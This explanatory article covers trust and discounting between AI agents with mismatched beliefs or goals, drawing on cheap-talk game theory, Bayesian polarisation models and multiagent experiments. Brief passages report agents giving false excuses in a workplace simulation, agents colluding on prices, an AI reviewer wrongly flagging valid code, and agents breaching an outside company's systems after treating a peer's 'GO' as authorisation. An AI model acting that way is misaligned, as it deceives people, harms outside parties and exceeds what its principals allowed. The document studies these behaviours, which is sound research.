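# Mutual distrust between AI systems with mismatched world models or objectives

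## What it means for one AI system to discount another

AI systems increasingly act on information from other AI systems. An *agent*, a language model that carries out a task by taking actions and calling software tools, may have another agent search a database, review code or quote a price, and then build on the result. Whether it should rely on that result depends on the other agent's information and goals, which may differ from its own.

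Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simple experiment in which a listener agent has to choose between routes it cannot observe. Four scouts, scripted stand-ins for other agents, each report on part of the truth, such as the speed of a certain route, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. Nobody tells the listener that any scout might be unreliable. When a scout reports that a route is fast, the listener can take the route, check the report against what the other scouts have said, or ignore it. Because the reports overlap, a lie will eventually contradict an honest report, and a listener that keeps track can work out which scout to discount.

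The listener's *world model* is what it treats as true or likely about its environment, including the scouts. Its *objective* is what it is trying to achieve, whether that comes from training or from instructions. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before it sees a piece of evidence. In this example, the prior is how likely the listener thinks the route is to be fast before any scout reports. The scouts are *peer agents*, AI systems with no authority over the listener. A peer's message can inform the listener but cannot give it permission to do anything. Authority belongs to the *principal*, the person or organisation whose instructions an agent is supposed to follow.

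*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes software agents, older than language models, whose designers stored beliefs, desires and intentions as separate parts that anyone could inspect. Agents built on language models typically have no such parts, so observers, including other agents, have to infer their beliefs and goals from their behaviour.

### Doubting what a source knows and doubting what it wants

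An agent *discounts* a report when it changes its beliefs or actions less in response than it would if it knew the source was reliable and honest. It might do this out of *distrust of competence*, because it thinks the source is likely to be wrong, or out of *distrust of motive*, because it thinks the source gains from misleading it.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that motive is a larger problem than error in human communication, because other people are mistaken about as often as we are but their interests rarely match ours exactly. The point about error does not obviously carry over to AI systems, which can differ a great deal in the age of their training data and in what they can look up.

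A mismatch of world models can lead an AI reviewer to flag valid work as an error. Cursor, a code editor, has an AI reviewer called BugBot that comments on proposed changes to a program. In *FALSE BUG*, a complaint on Cursor's forum about a June 2025 build of the editor, a user describes a change that switched a program to a newer Anthropic model. BugBot flagged the new model name as invalid because "Claude 4" did not exist, and warned that the program would fail. The name was valid. The user guessed that BugBot ran on an older model and had not been given the date. BugBot objected only to the name, so it would have raised the same objection to a change written by another agent. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that a judge model that cannot seek outside evidence has to rely on its priors, and may penalise valid work that is unfamiliar to it. BugBot's error came from a gap in its own knowledge,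 and nobody involved had anything to gain from misleading anyone.

Mismatched objectives lead to a different kind of doubt. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which personal agents divide up work on behalf of their employees. Alice and Carol each privately refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, but one of them has to. Their agents therefore compete for T2, the task without Bob, while other agents keep asking them for reasons. In one run, Alice's agent cited a scheduling problem, and Carol's agent reasoned, "they want Alice on T2, so they're exaggerating the scheduling obstacle." Carol's agent then pointed out in the shared channel that Alice had free hours that day.

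Across 82 runs, a judge model that read the agents' reasoning and messages counted 187 occasions on which one agent concluded or suspected that another was not being truthful. These occurred in 60 of the runs. All the agents in a run used the same underlying model, so differences in training cannot explain the suspicion. The agents differed in whom they acted for and which private messages they could read. The judge did not test whether the agents' suspicions were correct, so the count does not measure their skill at catching lies. But deception was common in a version of the setting with a milder confidentiality instruction, where 107 of the 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob gave false or misleading reasons.

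Two AI systems can have different world models but the same objectives, or the reverse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a human and an AI assistant with the same preferences may still decide differently because they hold different beliefs. Someone who saw only the decisions could easily mistake a difference of belief for a difference of purpose, and the two need different remedies. Better evidence can settle a doubt about another system's competence, but a system that suspects the other's motives will also suspect any new evidence the other provides.

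### How far a report should move a listener

Probability theory gives discounting an exact form. The *likelihood ratio* of a report is the chance that the source would make the report if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would do so if the claim were false. The listener multiplies its prior odds by this ratio to get its new odds.

Suppose a scout calls a route fast 80% of the time when it is fast and 20% of the time when it is slow. The likelihood ratio of that report is 80/20, or 4, so a listener that starts at even odds moves to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the scout calls the route fast equally often in either case, the ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 50%, however emphatic the message. If the scout calls routes fast more often when they are slow, the ratio is below 1 and the listener should treat the report as evidence that the route is slow. A ratio of one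 quarter moves the listener from 50% to 20%. A listener discounts a source when it uses a ratio closer to 1 than it would use for a source known to be good.

Usually the listener does not know which kind of source it has. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models a listener that only partly believes a description of how its source reports, like the reader of a newspaper whose slant is in dispute. The listener gives some weight to the stated reporting rule, divides the rest among other rules it considers possible, and updates on the weighted average. The calculation below applies this to the scout, again starting from even odds, with half the weight on the 80/20 rule and half on a suspicion.

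| What the listener half suspects | Belief that the route is fast after the report "fast" | Belief that the route is slow after the report "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full trust in the 80/20 rule) | 80% | 80% |
| The scout is guessing at random | 65% | 65% |
| The scout wants the route used and always reports "fast" | 60% | 80% |

A listener that doubts the scout's competence has reason to discount everything the scout reports, but one that doubts only the scout's motives has reason to discount just the reports that serve the scout's interests. It can give full weight to a report that goes against them. To tell the two kinds of report apart, the listener must know what the scout's interests are, and that may be the hardest thing to find out when the agents have just met.

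A listener can also reject a report without thinking badly of the source. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) takes from the psychology of communication a distinction between vigilance toward the source, which concerns whether the speaker is competent and benevolent, and vigilance toward the content, which concerns whether the message fits what the listener already knows. In the terms used above, the prior reflects how well the content fits. If the listener had given the route a 1% chance of being fast, a report with a ratio of 4 would raise that only to about 4%. BugBot may have been in this position, since near certainty that no such model existed would have been enough for it to reject what the programmer said, whatever its view of the programmer. An agent that estimates the truth of a claim and the quality of its source together will also trust the source less after an improbable claim,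 which is how honest learners can come to distrust each other.

An agent cannot restore its credibility by announcing that it is an expert. The announcement is *cheap talk*, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot check, so a liar can send it as easily as anyone else.

An agent can fail as badly by refusing reports it has good reason to accept as by *credulity*, which means accepting reports that the available evidence gives reason to doubt, so more discounting is not necessarily safer. *Calibrated trust* means relying on a source as far as its record, its motives and the stakes warrant. The stakes matter because, as *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) points out, a reliable partner's work may still need checking when an error would be very serious, while checking an unreliable partner's work is a waste if the result could not change the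 decision.

### Why conduct is better evidence than self-report

One way to find out whether an agent trusts another is to ask it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), negotiating agents assess their counterparts after every game, and the assessments carry over into the next one. But a language model's statements about itself are generated text like any other, and *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model's reports about its own motivation may not indicate what it will do next.

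*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of a gap between how models judge advice and how they act on it. Six models received advice from an adviser with a hidden objective while they looked for a safe download among infected websites, picked the best deal among listings that included a scam, or chose which code patch to merge. Malicious advice cut their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to score the advised action between −1 and 1, every model gave harmful advice a negative score on average and good advice a positive one. The study used only 24 tasks, and asking for a score may have prompted scrutiny that the models did not otherwise apply. Even so, anyone who relied on the scores would have predicted far more resistance than the models showed.

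Researchers look at whether an agent accepts another agent's report, whether it checks the report, and what it discloses in return. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) infers trust from what an agent pays rather than what it says. It measures distrust by *costly verification*, which means paying to check another agent's work.

Each of these signs can mislead, because conduct also has other causes. An agent may buy a check because it misjudges what the check is worth. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Disclosure is probably the weakest sign of the three. When Taraz and colleagues tightened the confidentiality instruction and changed nothing else, the share of agents that revealed their employee's preference fell from 71% to 1%. Those agents were obeying a principal, so the drop is not evidence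 about their trust in the listener. Conduct also misses some doubt, since a fifth of the suspicions that Taraz and colleagues counted had no visible expression. A model's written reasoning, where available, can fill part of that gap, though it is not always a faithful account of what produced the behaviour.

### Where agents meet

The likely mismatch depends largely on the setting. Agents on a team run by one operator share an objective by design and differ mainly in what each has seen. Anthropic ran such a team of 45 agents, all with identical instructions to look for security flaws in open-source software. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and then a separate arbiter agent ruled on each one.

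Shared codebases are messier, because agents working on the same files may answer to different people. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, and each soon believed the others were obstructing it on purpose.

Agents competing in a market have opposed objectives, but they do not necessarily distrust one another. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, told each to maximise its own profit and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

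An agent has the least information about its partners in open networks, where agents with different owners meet as strangers. Dignum and Dignum give the example of an agent that buys a plane ticket for its owner and has to judge whether a suspiciously cheap seller will deliver. They add that most current systems treat every interaction as new and keep no record of how past partners behaved.

Theorists have mostly studied mismatched objectives and mismatched world models separately. In the cheap-talk game of the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, sender and receiver share a picture of the world but want different things. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026), a paper on telecommunications networks, concludes from this that even a perfectly calibrated receiver learns little from a capable sender if their objectives diverge. In models of honest learners, everyone wants the truth but their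 beliefs differ. Bargainers with different models of their situation face both problems, since their interests already conflict in part. Reputation scores can respond to either problem, but a score that records only outcomes cannot distinguish them, because a partner that failed to deliver may have been incompetent or dishonest.

Experiments with language models are more mixed. A peer that gives a model contrary or false reports may be misinformed or may be scripted to deceive, and the model often can't tell which. Chen's game varies only how reliable a teammate is, so it concerns competence. Agents that suspect sabotage are dealing with conflicting objectives, real or imagined. When a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the problem was closer to too much trust. Robinson and colleagues recount that one agent reasoned that it should not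 harm outside infrastructure, but then took the message "GO" from a peer as authorisation. Written rules for deployed agents have to cover both mismatched world models and mismatched objectives, because an agent may not know which it faces.

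## The cheap-talk game: a sender who wants something else

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) presents economists' standard model of an agent that discounts another's reports purely because of what the other wants. A *sender* knows something that a *receiver* needs to know and sends a cheap-talk message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

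Suppose one AI agent, the sender, runs a computing job, and a second agent, the scheduler, decides what share of a cluster of machines the job gets. Only the sender knows what share the job needs. In the simplest version of the model, this share, the *state* x, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The scheduler wants its action a, the share it hands over, to equal x. The sender wants a bit more, x + b, perhaps because its owner judges it on speed. The number b is the sender's *bias*. Each agent loses the square of the distance between a and the share it wants, so the scheduler loses (a − x)² and the sender loses (a − x − b)².

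Both agents know all of this, including b. The scheduler is certain that the job's agent knows x, so the agent's competence is not in doubt. The two have different objectives, and only the job's agent has seen x.

### Why the scheduler cannot believe an exact number

If b = 0.1 and a job needs 0.5 of the cluster, the job's agent wants 0.6. If the scheduler believed every request, the agent would ask for 0.6 and get it. The scheduler can foresee this and subtract 0.1 from every request, but then the agent does best by asking for 0.7. Whatever fixed amount the scheduler subtracts, the agent gains by adding 0.1 more than that to the job's need.

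The same problem arises with any code that gives each state its own message. The scheduler could work out x from the message and would hand over exactly x, so an agent whose job needs 0.5 would do better to send the message for 0.6. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. With any positive b, no equilibrium reveals the state exactly.

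Vaguer messages can still be truthful. Suppose the job's agent says only "low" or "high", and the dividing line starts at 0.5. The scheduler answers "low" with 0.25, the average need in the lower half, and "high" with 0.75. An agent whose job needs 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it says "high", as will every agent whose job needs more than 0.4. The scheduler adjusts its answers to 0.2 and 0.7, which moves the line to 0.35. These adjustments continue until the line settles at 0.3, where the scheduler answers "low" with 0.15 and "high" with 0.65. An agent whose job needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either answer. Agents below the line prefer "low" and agents above it prefer "high", so neither group has a reason to misreport.

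### How many intervals are possible

The general case works the same way. Let one message cover the states from p to q and the next cover the states from q to r. The scheduler answers with the midpoints, (p + q)/2 and (q + r)/2. A sender exactly at q must be indifferent between them, so the share it wants must lie halfway:

q + b = (p + 2q + r)/4, and therefore r − q = (q − p) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N−1)b, and this sum must equal 1. The first interval has a positive length only if

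2N(N−1)b < 1.

For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 when N = 2 and 1.2 when N = 3, so an equilibrium can have two intervals but not three. Crawford and Sobel show that equilibrium messages take this interval form under much more general assumptions, though the exact numbers depend on the uniform distribution and the squared losses.

Within an interval of length L, the scheduler's average squared error is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval adds L³/12 to the scheduler's expected loss. For b = 0.1 the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no message, the scheduler would hand over 0.5 every time and lose 1/12, or about 0.083. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sender's loss is always the receiver's plus b². The table applies these formulas to the equilibrium with the most intervals.

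| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss | Sender's loss if the receiver knew the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.063 |

The last two columns show that the sender is also worse off. With b = 0.1, it would lose only 0.010 if it could commit to telling the truth. Because it cannot, it loses 0.041.

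At b = 1/4 the condition fails even for two intervals, and the messages convey nothing. This is because an agent whose job needs no machines has no reason to admit it. That agent wants 0.25 of the cluster. It gets 0 if it admits the job needs nothing and 0.5 if it passes for an average job. Both are equally far from what it wants, so it is indifferent. With any larger bias it prefers to pass for average, as does every other agent.

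Game theorists call it *babbling* when the sender's messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is an equilibrium at every level of bias, because a receiver that ignores all messages gives the sender no reason to make them informative. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes babbling as the only outcome that classical theory predicts when incentives diverge, but in this model that is true only when b is at least 1/4. Crawford and Sobel show that when b is smaller, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if they could agree on one before the sender learns the state, but two agents that meet as strangers may not reach it.

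### Discounting without a lie

Suppose the job needs 0.9 of the cluster and its agent truthfully says so. With b = 0.1, the scheduler treats this as equivalent to "high" and allocates 0.65. It discounts the number because it knows what the agent wants, not because it has caught the agent lying. In equilibrium, "high" is true whenever the agent says it. People discount claims in a similar way. Robinson and colleagues cite a finding that scientific research loses credibility with people who learn that a private company paid for it.

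Most of the discount falls on "high", which leaves a range of 0.7, while "low" places the job's need within a range 0.3 wide.

More cheap talk would not help the job's agent. To let more information through, something in the set-up has to change.

### When the receiver does not know the bias

The scheduler above knows b exactly. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) instead studies a receiver that cannot tell whether its sender is a friend, who shares its objective, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They interact repeatedly, and the receiver learns after each round whether the report was true. An enemy then has reason to tell the truth for a while and save its lie for a high-stakes round.

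A clean record can therefore be weak evidence of good motives. Suppose a friend always tells the truth and the receiver starts at even odds. If an enemy would lie half the time, one true report moves the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of a friend. But if an enemy would also always tell the truth while the stakes are low, a true low-stakes report is equally likely from a friend or an enemy, and even a hundred of them leave the odds even. A reputation score that counts successes without regard to the stakes has this weakness.

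Reputation can also distort an honest adviser's reports, as the economist Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001). Suppose a receiver asks an adviser whether to buy a piece of software. A biased adviser always says "buy", while an honest one says what it believes and is right 80% of the time. The receiver initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased. The adviser says "buy", and the purchase turns out well. Because a biased adviser was certain to say "buy" and an honest one had only an 80% chance of saying it, the probability that the adviser is honest falls from 50% to 44%. "Don't buy" would have raised it to 100%, whether or not the advice was correct.

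An adviser that shares the receiver's objective and wants the receiver to listen next time therefore has a reason to say "don't buy" when it believes the receiver should buy. It misreports only because the receiver suspects that their objectives differ. In Morris's model, if the adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information.

### When the sender can show evidence

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into cheap talk and a line of work that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. In their models, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses.

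Suppose the job's agent can attach a usage log that proves what the job needs. If the scheduler gave every agent without a log 0.5, agents whose jobs need more would all attach theirs. The jobs without logs would then need 0.25 on average, so the scheduler would give them 0.25 instead, and agents whose jobs need more than that would attach logs too. This unravelling continues until every agent has a reason to attach a log unless its job needs nothing. The scheduler therefore assumes that a job without a log needs nothing, and it always learns what the job needs.

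The result holds for any positive b. A sender with a bias of 0.3, whose unsupported messages convey nothing, reveals the exact state once it can prove it. The scheduler's suspicion now helps the scheduler, because it makes staying silent worse for the agent than showing the log. But the argument requires the scheduler to know that the log exists. If some honest agents have no log to show, silence no longer proves that an agent is hiding something, and a scheduler that assumes the worst will give those honest agents too few resources.

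### Agents that learn to communicate

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that game theorists ask which ways of using a set of messages are equilibria, while researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through trial and error with rewards, ask whether training will find a useful code. If agents fail to communicate in an experiment, the reason may therefore be that no informative equilibrium exists, or only that training didn't find one.

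In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents to negotiate how to divide a set of items. The agents could exchange proposals, whose meaning the game fixed, and symbols with no built-in meaning, which served as cheap talk. Self-interested agents reached fair deals through proposals but did not learn to use the symbols. Agents that were also rewarded for their partner's outcome did learn to use them, which suggested that language needs cooperation to emerge. In 2021 experiments with a slightly modified version of the game, however, competing agents learned to communicate, provided that both gained from it.

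These were small networks that learned a code from scratch. Later work has moved in two directions, one of them theoretical. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) puts a simple learning algorithm in the sender's place in the Crawford–Sobel game. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how well each message has done in each state and favours the one with the highest estimate. The receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds as well as it can. When the two share an objective, the algorithm learns to send informative messages even if it starts out babbling.

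When the sender is biased, Calvano and colleagues find that learning never settles and the interval equilibria are unstable. In their simulations, the sender uses a single message for all states above some threshold. Below it, the messages are nearly exact but keep shifting, because the sender in each state gains by using the message for the state just above. Sender and receiver both do better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium, but this depends on the receiver adjusting its interpretation as the messages shift. A receiver that relied on old meanings would give the sender too much.

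### Language models as biased senders

The other approach is to test language models, which already share a language and have had no training in the game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the role of sender, with a bias between 0 and 0.12, and collected 39,569 responses. Without further help, the models reported the state plus their bias rather than an interval, so a model with b = 0.08 and a state of 0.5 would report 0.58. On a scale from 0 (the message gives no information about the state) to 1 (it identifies the state exactly), messages at b = 0.12 scored 0.82 on average, compared with 0.18 for the best equilibrium. The results were almost the same whether the prompt urged the models to be honest or to maximise their own payoff. The averages exclude one of the eight models, Llama-3.3-70B, because it often broke the required format.

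Some models could produce the equilibrium. When the prompt gave the right number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The formula is standard, so the successful models may have memorized it. When the prompt gave an impossible number instead, only Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected it more than rarely, in 9 to 35% of messages.

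These results don't establish that the models are honest. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, so it learned to subtract the exaggeration. With such a receiver, reporting intervals would have left the sender worse off than its transparent exaggeration did. It is not yet known how the models would behave when vagueness benefits the sender.

How much an agent should discount a biased sender depends on how the sender behaves as well as on its objective. A scheduler that responded to these models as the theory prescribes at b = 0.12 would have an expected loss of 0.035. Subtracting 0.12 from each report would have brought that loss close to zero, but a strategic sender would exploit such a fixed rule.

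### Whether language models allow for a speaker's motive

Human receivers often do worse than the theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* points to research on credulity in which receivers knew the sender's incentives and still gave its messages too much weight. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in three experiments.

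In the first, two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. The second player then saw either advice from the first or the first player's actual answer, which it had supposedly spied on. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each playing both roles, shifted their estimates less toward advice than toward a spied answer, and less when the players were competing. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they shifted further toward the other player in every condition, and usually much further than people do.

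The second experiment compared models with a formal account of a listener who considers the speaker's motives. The speaker gives weight λ to the listener's reward and 1 − λ to its own, so a speaker with λ = 0 is purely selfish. The listener infers the product's quality from the recommendation by considering how likely such a speaker would be to make it if the product were good or bad. Unlike Crawford and Sobel's receiver, this listener assumes that the speaker expects to be taken literally, so the reasoning stops after one step.

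Wu and colleagues described recommendations from 16 speakers, who varied in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to earn. They asked each model how much it trusted each speaker, how attractive the incentive was, and how good the product was likely to be, then checked whether the third answer followed from the other two as the formal account requires. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models trained to reason at length did worse, with 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it was the listener but −0.14 when it was advising a user.

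The third experiment used the text of 300 paid promotions from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. All the correlations for the three models tested were below 0.2, and several were close to zero. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but never above 0.31. The models also did better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that the extra material distracted them. The correlations may have fallen partly because every speaker was being paid, so the speakers probably differed less than in the second experiment. The test measures whether a model's ratings fit together, not whether the products were any good, so a low correlation does not mean that the advertisements fooled the models.

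The models in these experiments are now old, and the speakers were people or, in the circle game, copies of the same model. Newer evidence also suggests that models respond to a motive when it is obvious. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) placed agents in an audit and had a partner or the chief financial officer press them to change an estimate. Some messages included an inducement, such as a hint about employment, and others included filler of the same length. The inducement made the agents move less in the direction urged and raised the rate at which they escalated the matter by 41 percentage points. The agents may have been refusing a bribe more than discounting a biased source, but the experiment does not separate the two.

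### An application to network control

*Agents That Model Agents* applies the interval formula to language-model agents that run a mobile network. If two agents' preferred actions differ by b, the paper puts the credible information in a message at no more than log₂ N bits, where N is the largest possible number of intervals. Agents with similar objectives might be able to distinguish "critical", "high", "moderate" and "low" load. As their objectives move apart, they can distinguish only "high" and "low", and from b = 1/4 they can't credibly communicate anything about the load, however fast the connection. When there is more than one interval, a message carries less information than the limit on average, because the intervals are not equally likely. At b = 0.1, there are two possible messages, and the average is about 0.88 bits, compared with a limit of 1.

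The paper reports that capacity fell to zero at the predicted point but does not explain how it produced the curve. Its simulation of a network cell tested distrust of competence, since the agents differed in their training and in the data they could see. Four of the five had never encountered a signalling storm, in which many devices try to reconnect at once, and they mistook it for an idle network. To use the 1/4 threshold, an operator would also have to measure its agents' objectives on the model's scale, which assumes uniformly distributed states and squared losses.

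The limit also applies only in equilibrium. The senders that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested conveyed far more information than it allows because they did not exploit their position. An operator does better to read the formula as the most information a receiver can count on from a sender that takes every advantage.

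## Honest learners who distrust those who disagree

Two agents with the same objective can come to distrust each other if they start from different beliefs and neither knows how reliable the other is. Suppose two agents review a change to a program, and both want only to know whether it is safe. The first thinks there is a 90% chance that it is safe, and the second thinks there is a 10% chance, perhaps because they saw different code in training. Each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other is a reliable judge. They then tell each other what they think of the change.

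### Revising trust along with belief

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of such a listener in 2003, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. The listener doesn't know which kind it has, so it uses each report to revise both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source.

The first agent hears "unsafe". There are three ways this could have happened:

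- The change is unsafe and the source is reliable, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.
- The change is unsafe and the source guessed correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015.
- The change is safe and the source guessed wrongly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135.

These probabilities add up to 0.22. The change is safe only in the last case, so the agent's belief that it is safe falls to 0.135/0.22, or 61%. The source is reliable only in the first case, so its trust in the source falls from 70% to 0.07/0.22, or 32%.

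| Belief that the change is safe | Report | Belief afterwards | Trust afterwards (70% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | "safe" | 98% | 81% |
| 90% | "unsafe" | 61% | 32% |
| 50% | "safe" | 85% | 70% |
| 10% | "safe" | 39% | 32% |

The bottom row shows the second agent, which hears "safe" and does the same calculation with the roles reversed. Both agents reported honestly, but each now thinks the other was probably guessing.

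Their beliefs have moved closer, from 80 percentage points apart to 23, but the first agent now trusts its colleague less on other questions. If the first agent has no opinion on some other change, a report from its colleague would once have moved it from 50% to 85%. The same report now moves it only to 66%.

If the second agent runs a new, independent check and again reports "unsafe", the first agent's trust recovers to 48%, because a source that guesses would contradict itself half the time. The first agent's belief that the change is safe falls to 47%. Repeating the first report without a new check should have no effect.

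### When a listener expects the opposite of the truth

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a listener never moves away from what a source reports, because it assumes that the source is at worst guessing. In Laputa, a simulation by Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, listeners also allow for sources that are wrong more often than right. Olsson (2013) explains in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* that each listener spreads its belief over all possible levels of reliability, from always wrong to always right. If the source's expected reliability is r, a message in favour of a claim has a likelihood ratio of r/(1 − r). With r = 0.38 the ratio is about 0.61, so the message lowers an undecided listener's belief in the claim from 50% to 38%.

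Olsson follows two agents that start with this level of distrust. Both lean towards the same claim and argue only for what they believe, so at first both argue for it. Each takes the other's argument as evidence against the claim, and the second agent soon loses enough confidence to start arguing the opposite. The first agent, still distrustful, takes this as evidence that the claim is true. From then on, every argument pushes them further apart, until the first is certain that the claim is true and the second is certain that it is false. Their trust in each other keeps falling, because each keeps hearing things it thinks are wrong from a source it already distrusts.

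In these simulations, a group tends to split when its agents' trust in each other doesn't match their conduct. Distrust can split a group, but agents that trust each other also tend to split if they argue for things they don't believe. Agents that distrust each other and do argue for things they don't believe become more confident in their shared starting view, much as trusting and honest agents do.

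Three critics of the model later simulated 285 kinds of group, and every kind polarised to some degree. They also found that agents polarise even if their trust never changes, though more slowly. In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (2020), Olsson attributes the result to two features of the model: listeners update on the average reliability they expect, and they allow for sources that are systematically wrong.

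### Discounting evidence because of who produced it

Agents that exchange only opinions have little basis for judging them besides each other's reliability. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) shows that exchanging evidence does not guarantee that agents will do better.

Each agent in their model repeatedly chooses between two actions. All the agents know that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, but the agents know only that its success rate is either slightly higher or slightly lower than A's. Each agent has a *credence*, the probability it assigns to B being better. It tries whichever action it thinks is better a fixed number of times and shows the results to everyone. Because A's success rate is already known, only agents that favour B produce useful evidence.

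If agents treat everyone's results alike, the group always reaches a consensus, as the follow-up *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) also reports. The consensus can be wrong, because a run of bad luck may lead every agent to give up on B.

O'Connor and Weatherall then let agents doubt whether the results they see are genuine. The agents use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for learning from uncertain evidence. If H is the hypothesis that B is better and E is the reported result, then

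new credence in H = P(H given E) × P′(E) + P(H given not E) × P′(not E),

where P′(E) is how sure the listener is that the result really occurred. This depends on d, the distance between the listener's credence and the source's, and on a mistrust multiplier m:

P′(E) = 1 − min(1, d·m) × (1 − P(E)).

Here P(E) is the probability the listener gave the result before hearing about it. A listener with the same credence as the source has d = 0 and accepts the result completely. Once d·m reaches 1, P′(E) equals P(E), and the listener learns nothing. Between these extremes, substituting the second formula into the first shows that the listener's credence moves a fraction 1 − d·m of the distance it would move if the listener fully trusted the result.

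Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time, the alternative is 40%, and m = 2. A believer who starts with a credence of 0.60 tries B ten times in each of two rounds and gets seven successes each time. The table shows the believer and two possible sceptics, each paired with the believer separately.

| | Believer | Sceptic starting at 0.30 | Sceptic starting at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
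| After the first seven successes | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| After the second seven successes | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The sceptic that starts at 0.30 ends just above 0.50, so it begins to test B and will probably learn the truth. The one that starts at 0.25 also moves towards the believer in the first round, but the believer moves further in the same direction. The distance between them grows from 0.35 to 0.52, past the cut-off of 0.50, so this sceptic stops listening. It will never test B or change its mind, however many more successes there are.

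Stable polarisation of this kind occurs only when m is greater than 1. At m = 1, agents always influence each other a little and eventually agree, though they take two to three times as long on average as agents that don't discount. At m = 1.1, an agent with a credence of 0.04 already ignores one with a credence of 0.99. O'Connor and Weatherall varied m from 0 to 3, along with the size of the group, the number of trials per round and the advantage of B. They found that 50% of runs ended in polarisation, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one, but caution that these shares depend on the settings they chose. Greater mistrust led to more polarisation and left more agents believing that A was better.

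In another version, listeners suspect that sources whose beliefs are far from their own are trying to mislead them. When d·m exceeds 1, these listeners become less confident in whatever the evidence supports. Polarisation becomes slightly more common, and the sceptics' credences drop below 0.01 instead of settling at various low values.

The discount depends on what the source believes, regardless of its results, so a sceptic would discount a believer's bad results for B as heavily as its good ones. A biased sender is different, because its reports against its own interests deserve full weight.

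O'Connor and Weatherall illustrate the pattern with a long dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides treat patients, want to help them, and have access to similar evidence. But the doctors who doubt that chronic Lyme disease exists regard their opponents as quacks, and their opponents think the sceptics serve the insurance industry. A disagreement about facts can make people distrust each other's motives as well as their competence, even when their objectives are largely the same.

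### Why agents with common priors should agree

A well-known theorem seems to rule out lasting disagreement of this kind. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) shows that if two people start with the same prior and their *posteriors* for an event are *common knowledge*, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have different information. A posterior is the probability a person assigns to the event after taking their information into account. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

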